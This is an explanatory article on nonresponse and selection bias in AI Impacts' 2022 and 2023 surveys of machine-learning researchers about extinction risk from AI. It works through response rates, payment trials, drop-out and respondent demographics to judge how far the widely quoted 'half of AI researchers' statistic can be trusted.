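# Nonresponse and selection bias in the AI Impacts survey of researchers on extinction risk

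## 2022: the survey, its headline figure and how nonresponse can distort it

Between June and August 2022, AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, asked machine-learning researchers when AI will match human abilities and what that will mean for humanity, in a survey called the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (2022 ESPAI). The headline figure is that 48% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an "extremely bad" long-run outcome, with human extinction as the example. Writers and campaigners restated this as half of AI researchers seeing a 10% chance of extinction. However, only about 17% of the people AI Impacts contacted had replied, and critics say that worried researchers were more likely to reply.

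### The sample and the "extremely bad" question

Katja Grace, the lead researcher at AI Impacts, ran the survey with Ben Weinstein-Raun. Almost all the questions came from an earlier survey, the 2016 ESPAI. AI Impacts has ties to organisations that take extinction risk from AI seriously. Grace was also a research associate at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) acknowledges funding from Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which both support work on reducing that risk.

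According to *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), AI Impacts took everyone who had published in 2021 at NeurIPS or ICML, two of the main machine-learning conferences, and randomly divided them between its own survey and one that other researchers were running. It split them this way because, according to Grace and colleagues, the two surveys shared the collected email addresses equally. AI Impacts then wrote to everyone in its half whose address it could find, about 4,271 people. By 3 August, 738 of them had answered at least part of the survey, a response rate of 17%, and 536 of those (73%) reached the end.

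Because the split was random, the people contacted were a fair cross-section of authors at those two conferences, apart from any whose addresses AI Impacts could not find. Those who replied may not be representative, because they chose whether to respond.

The "extremely bad" question was about "high-level machine intelligence", which AI Impacts defined as unaided machines doing every task better and more cheaply than human workers. AI Impacts asked respondents to assume that such machines will exist at some point, and to say how good or bad they expected "the overall impact of this to be on humanity, in the long run" by dividing 100% probability among five outcomes.

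| Outcome | Median | Mean |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Extremely good (e.g. rapid growth in human flourishing) | 10% | 24% |
| On balance good | 20% | 26% |
| More or less neutral | 15% | 18% |
| On balance bad | 10% | 17% |
| Extremely bad (e.g. human extinction) | 5% | 14% |

(The medians do not add up to 100% because each is the middle answer for one outcome taken separately.)

The mean for the worst outcome is almost three times the median, so the answers were skewed. A quarter of respondents put the worst outcome at 0%, and 48% put it at 10% or more. In *No, 50% of AI researchers don't believe there is a 10% risk*, the journalist Mathias Sundin counts 50 people, out of the 559 who answered the question, who gave the worst outcome a probability of at least 50%. By comparison, 110 gave the best outcome a probability of at least 50%.

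The median of 5% and the headline figure of 48% summarise the same answers, though the first sounds mild and the second alarming. People tend to give probabilities in round numbers, so many answers were exactly 5% or exactly 10%. With the answers in ascending order, the middle one happened to fall just before the 10% answers began. If about a dozen of the 559 respondents had answered 10% instead of 5%, the median would have doubled, while the headline figure would have risen from 48% to 50%.

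The headline figure is also conditional on the existence of machines better than humans at everything, and it has no time limit. People who quote it tend to leave out both details. A respondent who thought such machines were two centuries away could still give 10%.

### The extinction questions and the two origins of "half of AI researchers"

The wording "Extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" doesn't specify how bad an outcome must be to count, so a respondent might have had in mind a lasting dictatorship or a ruined economy. Grace (2022) wrote in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, her announcement of the results, that the levels of badness "seemed ambiguous in retrospect" and that she had added two questions about extinction for this reason. Both concerned the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". One named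 "future AI advances" as the cause, and the other "human inability to control future advanced AI systems".

These extinction questions come near the end of AI Impacts' questionnaire, after the items on AI safety research and just before the demographic ones. Each went to a different random subset of respondents, and 149 people answered the first and 162 the second. The median answer was 5% for the question about AI advances in general and 10% for the one about the inability to control AI.

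These medians are inconsistent, because extinction through loss of control is one way AI advances could cause extinction and so cannot be more probable than extinction from AI advances overall. AI Impacts offered two explanations. The first is noise, since different people answered each question and their answers need not agree. The second is the representativeness heuristic, the tendency to judge a specific, vivid story more likely than the general category that contains it. Grace added that the median lay close to the divide between 5% and 10%. This is a good explanation because the answers cluster at round numbers, and with about 150 people in each group, a handful of answers can move the median from one round number to the next.

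Grace also concluded that respondents to the older question had not been "catastrophizing merely disastrous AI outcomes". The similar medians support this, because respondents whose question used the word "extinction" gave numbers at least as high as those given for the vaguer "extremely bad".

The popular statistic therefore has two possible origins. One is the 48% from the "extremely bad" question, rounded up to half. The other is the 10% median on the "inability to control" question, since a median of 10% means at least half of the answers were 10% or higher. Sundin counted 81 such answers out of 162.

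The wording of later quotations often shows which of the two origins a writer was using. BroBible's *Half Of Artificial Intelligence Researchers Believe AI Could Cause Humans To Go Extinct* reported that Tristan Harris, a co-founder of the Center for Humane Technology, told audiences that half of AI researchers saw a 10% or greater chance of extinction "from our inability to control AI", which is the second origin. The physicist Max Tegmark was less specific. In *The 'Don't Look Up' Thinking That Could Doom Us With AI* (TIME, 2023), he wrote that half of AI researchers gave AI at least a 10% chance of causing human extinction, and linked to the AI Impacts results page, which gives both numbers.

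A third version mixes the two. In *You Can Have the Blue Pill or the Red Pill*, published in the New York Times, Harari, Harris and Raskin (2023) described AI Impacts' respondents as "over 700 top academics and researchers" behind the leading AI companies, and wrote that half of them had put the chance of extinction or similar disempowerment at 10% or more. That result comes from the extinction questions, which a few hundred people answered in total, while "over 700" counts everyone who answered any part of the survey. The description of the respondents is also inaccurate, since AI Impacts selected people for having published at a conference, regardless of seniority or employer.

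The more general extinction question would have supported only a milder claim. Its median was 5%, so fewer than half of the people who answered it gave 10% or more. Still, all these numbers are fairly close, and the choice between 48% and 50% hardly matters. It matters more that every version of the claim generalizes from "half of the respondents" to "half of AI researchers". The 48% describes 559 conference authors who chose to take the survey and stayed long enough to reach the question.

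### Four terms and a formula

Survey responses can be missing because of unit nonresponse, when an invited person does not take the survey; item nonresponse, when a person takes it but skips a question; or drop-out, when a person starts but leaves before the end. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its survey methods, from October 2025, counts drop-out as a kind of item nonresponse, but it helps to separate them for the 2022 ESPAI because their sizes were so different. About 3,530 of the 4,271 people contacted did not take the survey, and another 202 dropped out. Item nonresponse was small, as Grace and colleagues report that over 90% of the people who saw any given question answered it.

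People who never saw a question because AI Impacts did not assign it to them belong in none of these groups. The AI Impacts FAQ stresses this point, since a small number of answers can look like mass skipping. A random subset of respondents gives a noisier picture of the respondents but not a slanted one. (It inherits whatever slant the respondents as a group already had.)

Nonresponse bias is the error that arises because the people who answered differ from the people who did not. Its size follows from a short piece of algebra. Let *r* be the response rate, *A* the mean answer among respondents and *B* the mean answer that non-respondents would have given. The mean among everyone contacted is then

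*rA* + (1 − *r*)*B*.

The survey only yields *A*. The bias is the difference between the two:

*A* − [*rA* + (1 − *r*)*B*] = (1 − *r*)(*A* − *B*),

or, in words,

**bias = (share not responding) × (respondents' mean − non-respondents' mean).**

The formula works for percentages of people as well as for averages. If "worried" researchers are those who would give the "extremely bad" outcome a probability of at least 10%, and each of them scores 1 while everyone else scores 0, the mean score is the share of researchers who are worried.

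For the 2022 ESPAI, the first factor, the share of people who did not respond, is about 0.83. The second, the difference in opinion between respondents and non-respondents, is unknown because the non-respondents' opinions were not recorded. If both groups were equally worried, there would be no bias, however few people replied. A low response rate is therefore not itself evidence of bias, but it increases the bias that any difference in opinion produces. Suppose that 48% of respondents are worried but only 28% of non-respondents are. The survey would overstate the worried share by about 17 percentage points if 17% of people responded, compared with 4 points if 80% did.

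A larger survey does not by itself reduce nonresponse bias. The usual 95% margin of error, about 4 points either way for a figure of 48% among 559 people, covers only random sampling error, which shrinks as more people answer. If AI Impacts had written to ten times as many authors and again heard from 17% of them, with the same kinds of people replying, the margin would have narrowed to little more than 1 point, but the nonresponse bias would have been the same.

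### How far off the headline figure could be

Of the researchers contacted, 17% responded, and 48% of those respondents were worried, so worried respondents make up about 8% of everyone contacted (0.17 × 0.48). The total share of contacted researchers who were worried also depends on the views of the 83% who did not respond.

| Worried share among non-respondents (assumed) | Worried share among everyone contacted | Bias in the 48% figure |
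| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 8% | +40 points |
| 20% | 25% | +23 points |
| 40% | 41% | +7 points |
| 48% | 48% | none |
| 60% | 58% | −10 points |
| 100% | 91% | −43 points |

So the share of worried researchers among everyone contacted could be anywhere from about 8% to about 91%. The range is 83 points wide because 83% of those contacted did not respond. Critics have focused on the upper rows of the table, where the survey overstates the worry, but the arithmetic is equally compatible with a survey that understated it.

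The range is slightly wider than this, because the calculation treats all 738 respondents as if they had answered the "extremely bad" question, when only 559 did. According to Grace and colleagues, every participant was due to receive the question, and it came in the third of the questionnaire's seven parts, so most of the other 179 had probably left by then. Counting all 179 as non-respondents for this question lowers the effective response rate to 13% and widens the range to between 6% and 93%.

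In the worst case, nonresponse can distort the median more than the percentage. When fewer than half of the people contacted reply, the nonrespondents outnumber the respondents, so their answers could move the median to any value. If all of them would have answered 0%, the true median is 0%, and if all would have answered 90%, it is 90%. Without some assumption about the nonrespondents, the true median could be anywhere from 0% to 100%, even though the respondents' median was 5%. In practice the median may still be more reliable than the percentage, since a quarter of the respondents would have to differ from everyone else in quite particular ways to move it far, but that is a judgment about researchers rather than a mathematical result.

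Neither end of the range is plausible. The bottom requires that none of the roughly 3,500 non-respondents would have given 10% or more, though nearly half of respondents did, and the top requires that all of them would have. AI Impacts accepts that participation bias could have skewed the results, but Grace and colleagues say they looked for it and found none large enough to matter much. The remaining dispute is about which part of the range is plausible.

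## 2022 to 2023: invitations, payments and the first objections

A survey about the dangers of AI is likely to appeal most to people who already worry about them. AI Impacts therefore kept the subject vague until people opened the survey, and offered most invitees money, which should attract people regardless of their opinions.

### A vague invitation

The 2022 emails did not mention risk, timelines or artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most tasks). Grace said she had been "very ambiguous about the subject matter". In 2023, Grace and colleagues told recipients only that the topic was "the future of AI progress". Researchers who did not know that the survey asked about extinction could not have chosen to take it for that reason.

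Some recipients could still guess that the survey would ask about extinction risk. The emails included the organisers' names and affiliations, and a link to earlier work. AI Impacts points out in its FAQ that the 2022 link led to a Google Scholar page with nothing about extinction on it, but the 2016 ESPAI had been widely discussed, and anyone who remembered it could guess this. Those people are probably also more likely than most to have strong views about AI risk, in either direction.

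AI Impacts also sent reminders to people who had not replied. In the batches for which Grace later gave figures, 8–9% replied before any reminder and about 17% had replied in the end, so roughly half of the respondents probably needed a reminder. This is mildly reassuring, because enthusiasts for the topic would tend to reply to the first email, and reminders would then lower their share of respondents.

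### Whether payment helped

AI Impacts usually offered researchers $50 for about 15 minutes' work, a rate of about $200 an hour. Grace hoped that the money would motivate them more than the desire to express a particular view.

An invented example shows how payment could reduce selection bias. Suppose that 30% of researchers are worried, and that without payment 10% of the worried and 5% of the unworried reply. The selection ratio (how many times likelier a worried researcher is to respond than an unworried one) is then 2, and 46% of respondents are worried. Suppose that offering $50 brings in another 10% of each group, people who would take almost any short survey for that amount. The response rates rise to 20% and 15%, the selection ratio falls to 1.33, and the worried share of respondents falls to 36%, closer to the true 30%.

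The effect of payment on bias depends on whom the money attracts. If it doubled both response rates, to 20% and 10%, the survey would have twice as many respondents, but the selection ratio would still be 2 and the bias would be the same. The bias would also barely change if the money attracted hardly anyone.

Grace wrote in the comments on her post *How bad a future do ML researchers expect* (Grace, 2023) that payment had not made a large difference to the response rate in 2022, and so had "probably failed" to reduce any bias.

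A reader of *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (Grace, 2024) later suggested inviting fewer people, perhaps 4,000, and paying them $100 each. This is sensible in principle, because a higher response rate limits nonresponse bias, unlike a longer mailing list. Grace replied that she had tried $100 "last year" and that "if anything it lowered the response rate". She probably meant the 2022 survey, because the 2023 one offered either $50 or nothing. Perhaps $100 from a stranger looks like a scam, but I would not read much into the result, because Grace sent the 2022 invitations in small batches and changed several parts of them as she went.

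The 2023 ESPAI included a better test of whether payment raised the response rate. Before the main mailing, Grace and colleagues set aside two pilot groups of about 1,000 addresses each, 5% of the total. They offered one group $50 or an equivalent donation to charity, and the other nothing. Both groups got their invitations on 11 October and a reminder on 13 October. The paid group replied at a "substantially higher" rate, so AI Impacts offered the reward to everyone, including the unpaid pilot group.

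The pilot is much stronger evidence than Grace's impressions from 2022. With 1,000 people in each group and response rates around 10%, chance would rarely produce a gap of more than about 3 percentage points. But the comparison lasted only a few days, after which the unpaid group was offered the same payment. The pilot therefore can't rule out that payment made people reply sooner without making more of them reply in the end.

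The pilot also measured how many people replied, not whether they were less worried. Grace and colleagues cite research on online employer reviews in which incentives reduced bias, and they may have done so here too. Comparing the answers of the two pilot groups would test this more directly, although each group probably had too few early respondents to reveal anything but a large difference.

So payment probably does raise the response rate, at least at first. Whether it made the 2022 respondents more representative is unknown.

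### The MIRI logo

In August 2022, soon after AI Impacts announced the results, a researcher who had worked on a similar survey in 2019 asked if it knew whether the logo of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) had affected who took part. The survey had featured the logo fairly prominently, and MIRI, an organisation in Berkeley, is known for warning that advanced AI could destroy humanity. AI Impacts answered that it had no data on selection bias and could not think of a good way to measure it. It later clarified that it meant the effect of the logo in particular.

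Putting the logo on a random half of the invitations and comparing the answers would have measured its effect. Grace had done something related, which AI Impacts describes in a footnote to its 2025 FAQ. She sent the 2022 survey under various combinations of Oxford, the Future of Humanity Institute, MIRI, AI Impacts and no affiliation. Every combination of logos she tried got a response rate of 8–9% before reminders.

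Response rates varied more between the named affiliations, but in no sensible pattern. Invitations naming only Oxford did especially well, while those naming both Oxford and the Future of Humanity Institute, which was part of Oxford, did especially badly. Grace attributed this to noise. She also stressed that this "was not a careful scientific experiment", because she was trying to raise the response rate and favoured whichever variants looked promising. Still, she thinks she would have noticed if the MIRI or AI Impacts logos had notably encouraged people to take part.

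I think she is probably right about that, but a logo can change who replies without changing how many do. Suppose again that 30% of researchers are worried, and that 8.5% of everyone replies to a plain invitation. If the MIRI logo raised the rate to 12% among the worried and lowered it to 7% among the rest, the overall response rate would still be 8.5%, but 42% of the respondents would be worried instead of 30%. Similar response rates therefore rule out a logo that strongly attracts one group and doesn't affect the other, but not one that attracts some people and puts off others, as one would expect MIRI's to do.

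Readers also asked AI Impacts whether researchers concerned about AI were more likely to complete the survey. One of the people who ran it answered, "I'd guess very slightly, yes", and added that there was no easy way to get much evidence. If "very slightly" means 10% more likely, the headline figure should be about 46% instead of 48%, which would hardly matter. But neither the logo trials nor the payment trials tested this guess.

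### The objections of spring 2023

Few people outside the field paid attention to these details until spring 2023, when Tristan Harris and Max Tegmark were repeating the statistic to large audiences. Harris and his colleague Aza Raskin used it three times in their talk *The AI Dilemma*, which appeared on YouTube in April and which Harris promoted with a picture of a crashed aeroplane.

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who wrote a book on the backlash against technology companies, replied on 26 April with a Techdirt article, *Like The Social Dilemma Did, The AI Dilemma Seeks To Mislead You*. She had gone through the anonymised data and objected that only 149 people had answered one of the two extinction questions and 162 the other. These are 20% and 22% of the 738 respondents, or 3.5% and 3.8% of the 4,271 people AI Impacts had contacted.

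Weiss-Blatt also cited the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who had fact-checked the claim in a post titled *Do half of AI researchers believe…*. Mitchell pointed out that only 81 people had given a probability of 10% or higher, and was unconvinced by the survey. Weiss-Blatt thought it quite an exaggeration to present those 81, some of them students, as half of a field with hundreds of thousands of members. In May, Sundin made the same point more bluntly, writing that the question had "a response rate of 4 percent".

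Weiss-Blatt's other main objection was to the people behind the survey. MIRI was AI Impacts' fiscal sponsor, meaning it received and held money on AI Impacts' behalf. Besides Open Philanthropy, the funders included the Centre for Effective Altruism, part of a movement that gives high priority to extinction risk from AI. The FTX Future Fund, the charitable fund of Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, had pledged up to $250,000 for rerunning the 2016 survey, but according to AI Impacts, the exchange went bankrupt and the money never came. Weinstein-Raun had worked at MIRI for years, and Grace had written that AI "seems decently likely to literally destroy humanity". Weiss-Blatt compared this to Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a prominent vaccine opponent, conducting research on vaccine safety.

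In the AI Impacts FAQ, Grace responds to the part about money by writing that funding for this kind of work has been easy to find, so there is little incentive to please anyone. She adds that much of the money raised for the survey goes to respondents, and that it would be strange to spend $100,000 on reducing nonresponse bias and then feel obliged to introduce bias.

This is a fair answer about funders, but it doesn't address the possible influence of the surveyors' own beliefs. Someone who thinks AI may well destroy humanity can hope that other researchers agree without being paid to, and that hope could affect how they word questions or which result they put first. There is less reason to worry because almost all the questions dated from 2016, although the two extinction questions were new, and because AI Impacts published the data, which allowed Weiss-Blatt to do her recount.

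Biased question-writing is a different problem from nonresponse. The surveyors' affiliations can distort who responds only if the people invited recognise them and react. The logo raises the same problem, and neither Weiss-Blatt nor AI Impacts had good evidence on how large it was.

### Whether the response rate was really 4%

The counts of 149 and 162 are correct, but 4% is not a response rate in the usual sense, because most of the respondents who did not answer the question about the inability to control AI were never asked it. AI Impacts assigned the question at random to keep the survey short, which makes the result less precise but does not bias it.

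A fairer calculation excludes people AI Impacts would never have asked the question. The 536 people who finished the survey were 12.5% of everyone contacted. Grace and colleagues report that over 90% of those who saw a question answered it, so the response rate for an extinction question was between 11% and 13%. This is lower than the 17% that AI Impacts quotes for the whole survey, but about three times Sundin's figure.

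AI Impacts assigned questions at random to everyone except people who had taken the 2016 survey or the similar one from 2019. Those people got the same questions as before so that AI Impacts could track changes in their views. This probably made little difference to the extinction questions, which were new in 2022.

The small numbers do make the results noisier. Of the 162 people who answered the question about control, 81 gave at least 10%, and the margin of error on that 50% is about 8 points either way. If all 536 finishers had answered, it would have been about 4 points. Mitchell's "81 people" is a good reason not to care about the difference between 45% and 55%. It is not a reason to think that the true figure is 10%, and it would not be one even if the field had a million members, since the precision of a random sample depends on its own size and hardly at all on the size of the population.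 (The 162 were a random sample only of the respondents who got that far.)

### People who left before the end

Selection could also have occurred after people started the survey. One participant complained on Twitter that the questions' wording made it obvious that AI Impacts did not want an unbiased answer. If people who felt this way tended to quit before finishing, the remaining answers would make researchers seem more worried than they are.

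AI Impacts replies in its FAQ that unconcerned respondents can hardly have skewed the results by quitting the survey or skipping questions, because about 95% of respondents reached the end and nearly everyone answered two questions about extinction or something similar. In its worst case, the least concerned 5% of respondents left early, and the least concerned 5% of those remaining skipped the later extinction question. The true median would then be at roughly the 45th percentile of the recorded answers, where the answer is still 5%.

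This is a good reply, but it describes the 2023 ESPAI. In 2022, only 73% of respondents finished the survey. The extinction questions also reached far fewer of them, with 311 people (42% of respondents) answering one or the other. Most of the critics in the spring of 2023 were writing about the 2022 survey, so its drop-out needs a separate calculation.

The "extremely bad" question came fairly early in the survey, and 559 people answered it, or 76% of respondents. About 268 of them (48%) gave a probability of 10% or more. If none of the other 179 respondents would have done so, the share falls to 36% (268 out of 738). If all 179 would have, it rises to 61%. A simpler worst case, which assumes that the 27% who left the survey early were all unworried, gives 35%. That is slightly too low because only 24% of respondents didn't answer this question.

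The median is less certain than it was in 2023. If the 179 people who did not answer would all have said 0%, the true median would be the 34th percentile of the answers given. That is above zero, because only a quarter of those answers were 0%, but it could be below 5%.

It's unlikely that the 179 were all unworried, because most of them probably never saw the question. If at least 90% of the people who saw it answered, then at most 621 people saw it and at most 62 of those skipped it. The other 117 or more had already left, so they can't have been reacting to the words "human extinction" in that question. If the 62 were all unworried and the 117 had the same range of views as everyone else, the worried share would be 44%.

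The number of respondents fell by 179 before or at the "extremely bad" question but by only about 23 after it, even though the later parts included more about AI risk. This also counts against the idea that people left in protest. Grace and colleagues report that 711 people answered at least some of the forecasting questions, which ask for several pairs of years and probabilities. So almost everyone at least started on the forecasts, and I suspect that many of those who left found them tedious. Tedium could still be related to opinion, as people with little interest in the future of AI may give up sooner, but the link is probably weaker than it would be for people who left because they objected to the subject.

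In 2023, the only year for which these figures are available, 492 people opened the survey and left without answering anything, about 15% of those who opened it. AI Impacts counts them as non-respondents, so the 95% completion rate excludes them. They could see at most three pages before the survey required an answer, and only the third mentioned extinction, so many had probably left before reaching it. But some may have read that page and decided not to take part. Of those who answered the "extremely bad" question, 38% gave 10% or more. If all 492, along with the few respondents who left before that question, would have answered below 10%, the figure would fall to 31%.

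## 2023 to 2024: respondents compared with non-respondents

Surveyors can use public information, such as where researchers work and how often they are cited, to check whether a random sample of non-respondents resembles the people who replied. This does not show how the non-respondents would have answered. AI Impacts does not seem to have published such a comparison for the 2022 ESPAI. Grace and colleagues report on the 2022 and 2023 surveys together but compare respondents with non-respondents only for 2023, and the AI Impacts FAQ also mentions looking up non-respondents only in that year. The best evidence about 2022 therefore comes from similar surveys in 2016, 2019 and 2023.

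### Who replied in 2016, 2019 and 2023

The 2016 ESPAI surveyors contacted 1,634 authors from the same two conferences used in 2022, and 21% replied. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) compared 406 respondents with 399 randomly chosen non-respondents. It counts only 352 responses elsewhere, so the 406 may include people who barely started the survey. The non-respondents were more senior, averaging 11.1 years in the field and 4,528 citations, while respondents averaged 8.6 years and 2,741 citations. Women made up 10.0% of non-respondents and 5.4% of respondents. These differences are unlikely to be due to chance. The two groups' regions of origin were about the same.

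The paper describes the differences as small, which understates the gap in citations. A few highly cited authors can inflate an average like this, but a comparison on a logarithmic scale, which reduces their influence, still gives the typical non-respondent roughly 1.6 times as many citations as the typical respondent.

Another team, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, ran the 2019 survey. They contacted 2,652 authors from the same two conferences, and 20% replied. Their 2022 paper, *Forecasting AI Progress*, compared all 524 respondents with 446 non-respondents. Respondents had an average h-index of 14, against 20 for non-respondents (an h-index of 14 means 14 papers with at least 14 citations each). They were also more likely to work in academia (80% against 68%) and to be doing a PhD (33% against 20%). When the team considered all these characteristics together, only the h-index and academic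 work clearly predicted who replied. Men and women were about equally likely to reply. The team saw no "concerning levels of response bias".

The 2019 respondents gave the "extremely bad" outcome a median probability of 2% and a mean of 7%, compared with 5% and 14% in 2022. Most of the 2019 respondents were answering about a less capable kind of AI, one that could do over 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the typical paid worker, so the difference need not mean that the 2022 sample was more skewed.

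The 2023 survey had a response rate of 15%, and Grace and colleagues compared random samples of 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. People working in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women were 66% as common. Authors with 1,000 or more citations responded at 69% of the overall rate, and people in Asia at 84%. Roughly 10% of industry researchers, women and highly cited authors replied, as did about 13% of people in Asia.

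Respondents were more junior than non-respondents in all three surveys, and academics were overrepresented in at least two of them. The 2022 sample was probably skewed the same way, since it came from the same conferences as the 2016 and 2019 samples.

### Why correcting for these gaps changes little

These gaps bias the results only if the underrepresented groups hold different views. In 2023 the median answer to the "extremely bad" question was 5% in both industry and academia, so including more people from industry would probably not change the overall median much. The median was also 5% among people who had studied in Asia, in North America and elsewhere. On the extinction questions, the median was 10% for people who had studied in Asia and 5% for those who had studied in Europe or North America, so correcting for the shortage of Asian researchers would, if anything, raise those results.

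Women generally expected less extreme outcomes, both good and bad, but they made up only about a tenth of the researchers. Correcting for their lower response rate would raise their share of the sample by about 3 percentage points. Even if women were 20 points less likely than men to give the worst outcome a probability of at least 10%, this correction would lower the overall percentage of respondents who did so by only about 0.6 points.

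Seniority is the most consistent gap, and Grace and colleagues give the share of several groups that put the "extremely bad" outcome at 5% or more:

| Group in the 2023 ESPAI | Gave at least 5% |
| --- | --- |
| All participants | 57.8% |
| 1,000 or more citations | 59.0% |
| 10,000 or more citations | 56.3% |
| Started PhD by 2013 | 58.5% |
| Started PhD by 2003 | 54.7% |
| 5 or more years in current field | 54.4% |
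| 10 or more years in current field | 51.4% |
| 20 or more years in current field | 48.0% |

Highly cited authors were about as worried as everyone else. Even if authors with 1,000 citations were half of the people contacted, weighting responses to match would only raise the overall figure from 57.8% to 58.1%.

Time in the field makes more difference. The figure is almost 10 points lower for respondents with at least 20 years' experience than for all respondents. This group is probably small, as the median respondent had worked in their area for five years, so its 48.0% may be noisy. Correcting for its underrepresentation would also have little effect. If the group made up 10% of the people contacted but only 5% of respondents, the corrected overall figure should be about 57.3%. The decline matters more to readers who would give experienced researchers' opinions more weight, but that choice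 is separate from the problem of nonresponse.

### Selection by opinion within each group

None of this shows whether worried researchers were more likely to reply than unworried researchers of the same age, sex and workplace. If 30% of academics and 30% of industry researchers were worried, and the worried were twice as likely to respond in both groups, 46% of respondents would be worried. Respondents would still have the same mix of academics and industry researchers as the people contacted, so a demographic comparison would not reveal the bias. In their 2017 paper on the 2016 survey, Grace and colleagues acknowledged that they could not rule out bias from characteristics they had not measured.

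There are reasons to expect some selection of this kind. The National Academies' *Nonresponse in Social Science Surveys* (2013) lists how much a topic matters to people among the influences on whether they take part in a survey. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face (not Melanie Mitchell, who fact-checked the 2022 claim), says she ignored her invitation to the 2023 survey because she generally doesn't answer strangers who email her asking for more work. She thinks such surveys attract people who get less email and people who are "keen to have their voices heard", and so more junior people.

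How much email researchers get depends mostly on their seniority, which the comparisons covered and which makes little difference to their answers. Their desire to be heard is harder to measure. It could bias the results if worried researchers feel it more strongly than unworried ones, but it could also lead people who are tired of hearing about extinction to respond.

The same article describes one critic who declined the survey and one who took it. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the 2023 questions and declined to take part because he thought many of them took the perspective of an "AI-doomer". Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher in Amsterdam, took the survey and afterwards objected to its "baseless speculation" about extinction. Dietterich's refusal shows that selection by opinion happens, but two cases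 can't show how common it is.

The 2019 survey allows a more systematic test, although Zhang and colleagues did not present it as one. They also invited everyone who had answered in 2016, and 24% of those people replied. Their 2016 answers were on record, so we can check whether those who replied again had been unusually worried. Zhang and colleagues scored each person's expected outcome from −2 (extremely bad) to +2 (extremely good). In 2016 the average was 0.52 for everyone and 0.48 for the 68 people who answered this question in both years. Those who replied again had been very slightly more pessimistic, by an amount well within the margin of error.

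This test is some of the best evidence available because it compares opinions instead of demographics. But with only 68 people, it is too small to detect a moderate effect, and an average score is a poor guide to how many people saw a 10% chance of catastrophe. Everyone in the test had also replied to such a survey before, so it provides no evidence about people who never reply.

### Is 15% too low?

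In January 2024, readers argued about nonresponse under Grace's post on the 2023 results on the Effective Altruism Forum. A commenter, lilly, wrote that a 15% response rate was too low to reveal much about AI researchers in general, especially for a survey on such a loaded subject. Lilly said there is a consensus that rates below about 70% raise concerns about bias, and that many medical journals reject surveys with rates below 60%, giving thresholds of 60% for JAMA and 65% for the BMJ. Lilly also complained that the manuscript did not mention the response rate until about page 20. The 2025 journal version added a sentence to the abstract stating that most groups responded at similar rates, but the abstract still does not give the response rate.

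Grace and colleagues defend the 15% response rate as typical of large expert surveys. They cite an analysis of 199 online surveys in which the median response rate was 26% and the expected rate for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people was about 10%. Lilly replied that 26% is a lot higher than 15%, and that few large surveys pay participants nearly as well. Even if the rate is typical, the results could still be heavily biased.

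Research on whether response rates predict bias only partly supports lilly. *Against All Odds*, a paper on falling response rates, reports that meta-analyses by Groves (2006) and by Groves and Peytcheva (2008) found nonresponse to be a poor indicator of the average level of bias. *Issues Facing the Field* (Groves, Brick and colleagues, 2008) reaches the same conclusion. However, Cornesse and Bosnjak's 2018 meta-analysis of 69 papers found that surveys with lower response rates tended to have more bias. These findings are compatible if low response rates make bias somewhat more likely on average but are a poor guide to the bias in any particular survey. The 15% response rate therefore justifies checking for bias but not discarding the results.

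### How strong the selection would have to be

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, considered how large the bias might be in a reply to lilly. Roughly 40% of 2023 respondents gave at least a 10% chance to extinction or something similarly bad. If worried researchers were three times as likely to respond, he wrote, the true share would be only about 20%. He found a ratio of 3 "implausibly large" and would be surprised even by 2, because the invitation described the survey as being about progress in AI. Response rates differed between demographic groups by a factor of around 1.5 at most. He expected a similar difference between worried and unworried researchers, in either direction, so the true share might be 30% or 50%.

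The calculation behind these numbers is simple. Let *t* be the true share of worried researchers among the people contacted, *p* the response rate of the unworried and *k* the selection ratio, so that the worried respond at a rate of *kp*. Worried respondents are then *tkp* of everyone contacted, and unworried respondents are (1 − *t*)*p*. The observed worried share, *s*, is

*s* = *tkp* / [*tkp* + (1 − *t*)*p*] = *kt* / (*kt* + 1 − *t*).

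Solving for *t* gives

**true share = *s* / [*s* + *k*(1 − *s*)].**

The table applies this to the 48% of respondents in 2022 and the 38% in 2023 who gave the "extremely bad" outcome at least a 10% chance. It also shows what each ratio implies about who replied in 2022, when the overall response rate was 17%.

| Selection ratio | Worried who replied, 2022 | Unworried who replied, 2022 | True worried share, 2022 | True worried share, 2023 |
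| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.67 | 14% | 21% | 58% | 48% |
| 1 | 17% | 17% | 48% | 38% |
| 1.5 | 21% | 14% | 38% | 29% |
| 2 | 26% | 13% | 32% | 23% |
| 3 | 35% | 12% | 24% | 17% |

The response rate does not appear in the formula, but it limits how large the selection ratio can be. If 60% of people respond and 48% of respondents are worried, the ratio can't be above about 2.3, because at that point every worried person has replied. With a response rate of 17%, it could be as high as 10. This is a good argument for response-rate thresholds like those of the medical journals.

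A ratio of 10 is absurd, however. Even a ratio of 3 would mean that over a third of worried researchers answered an email that did not mention risk, compared with 12% of the rest. Christiano supported his scepticism with what statisticians call the piranha problem, which is that many factors can't all have large, independent effects on the same outcome. Views on AI risk are only indirectly connected to answering an email about AI progress. If they doubled the response rate, many other traits with a similar connection should also have large effects, but they can't all have them.

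This is persuasive against a ratio of 3 but less so against a ratio of 2. However, demographic gaps may be a poor guide to gaps in opinion. Working in industry affects how busy people are and how much they care about $50, whoever is asking, whereas an opinion about extinction affects whether people respond only if they guess what the survey is about. That suggests a ratio below 1.5. On the other hand, people who knew the earlier surveys could guess, and lilly thought they were more likely to respond. Christiano had already considered this, and thought it unclear whether familiarity would attract mainly worried people. Familiarity was probably less of a problem in 2022, when the survey was not yet famous.

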